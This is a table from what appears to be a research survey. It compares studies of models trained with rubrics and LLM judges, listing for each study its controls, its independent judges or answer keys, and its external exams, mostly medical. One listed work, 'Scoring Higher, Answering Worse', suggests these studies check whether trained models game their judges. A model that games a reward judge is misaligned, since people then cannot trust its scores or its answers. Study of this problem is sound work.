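| Goel and colleagues | Subjects outside the training data | Three stronger judges; 25 experts | Experts' choices between plans |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Untrained model shown the rubric; weak and strong training judges | Three judges from different developers | Judges without the rubric |
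| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Training on example answers; separate physicians' criteria; shortened answers | Answer keys | Medical and science exams; judges without the rubric |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary rubric training; rubric never removed | GPT-4.1; answer key | Medical exam |
| Hou and colleagues | Ordinary rubric training, including a longer run; randomly chosen guidance | Answer keys | Medical and science exams |
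| Rezaei and colleagues | Untrained model shown the rubric; weak and strong training judges | Newer judge from the same developer | Audit of medical claims |
| Fan and Yoon | GRPO and Dr. GRPO; required content removed from answers | Panel of three stronger judges; answer key | Questions about medical research |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Several attempts; supervised training; shuffled checklists; second model | Medical judge from another family; rule-based check | Rule-based check against labels |
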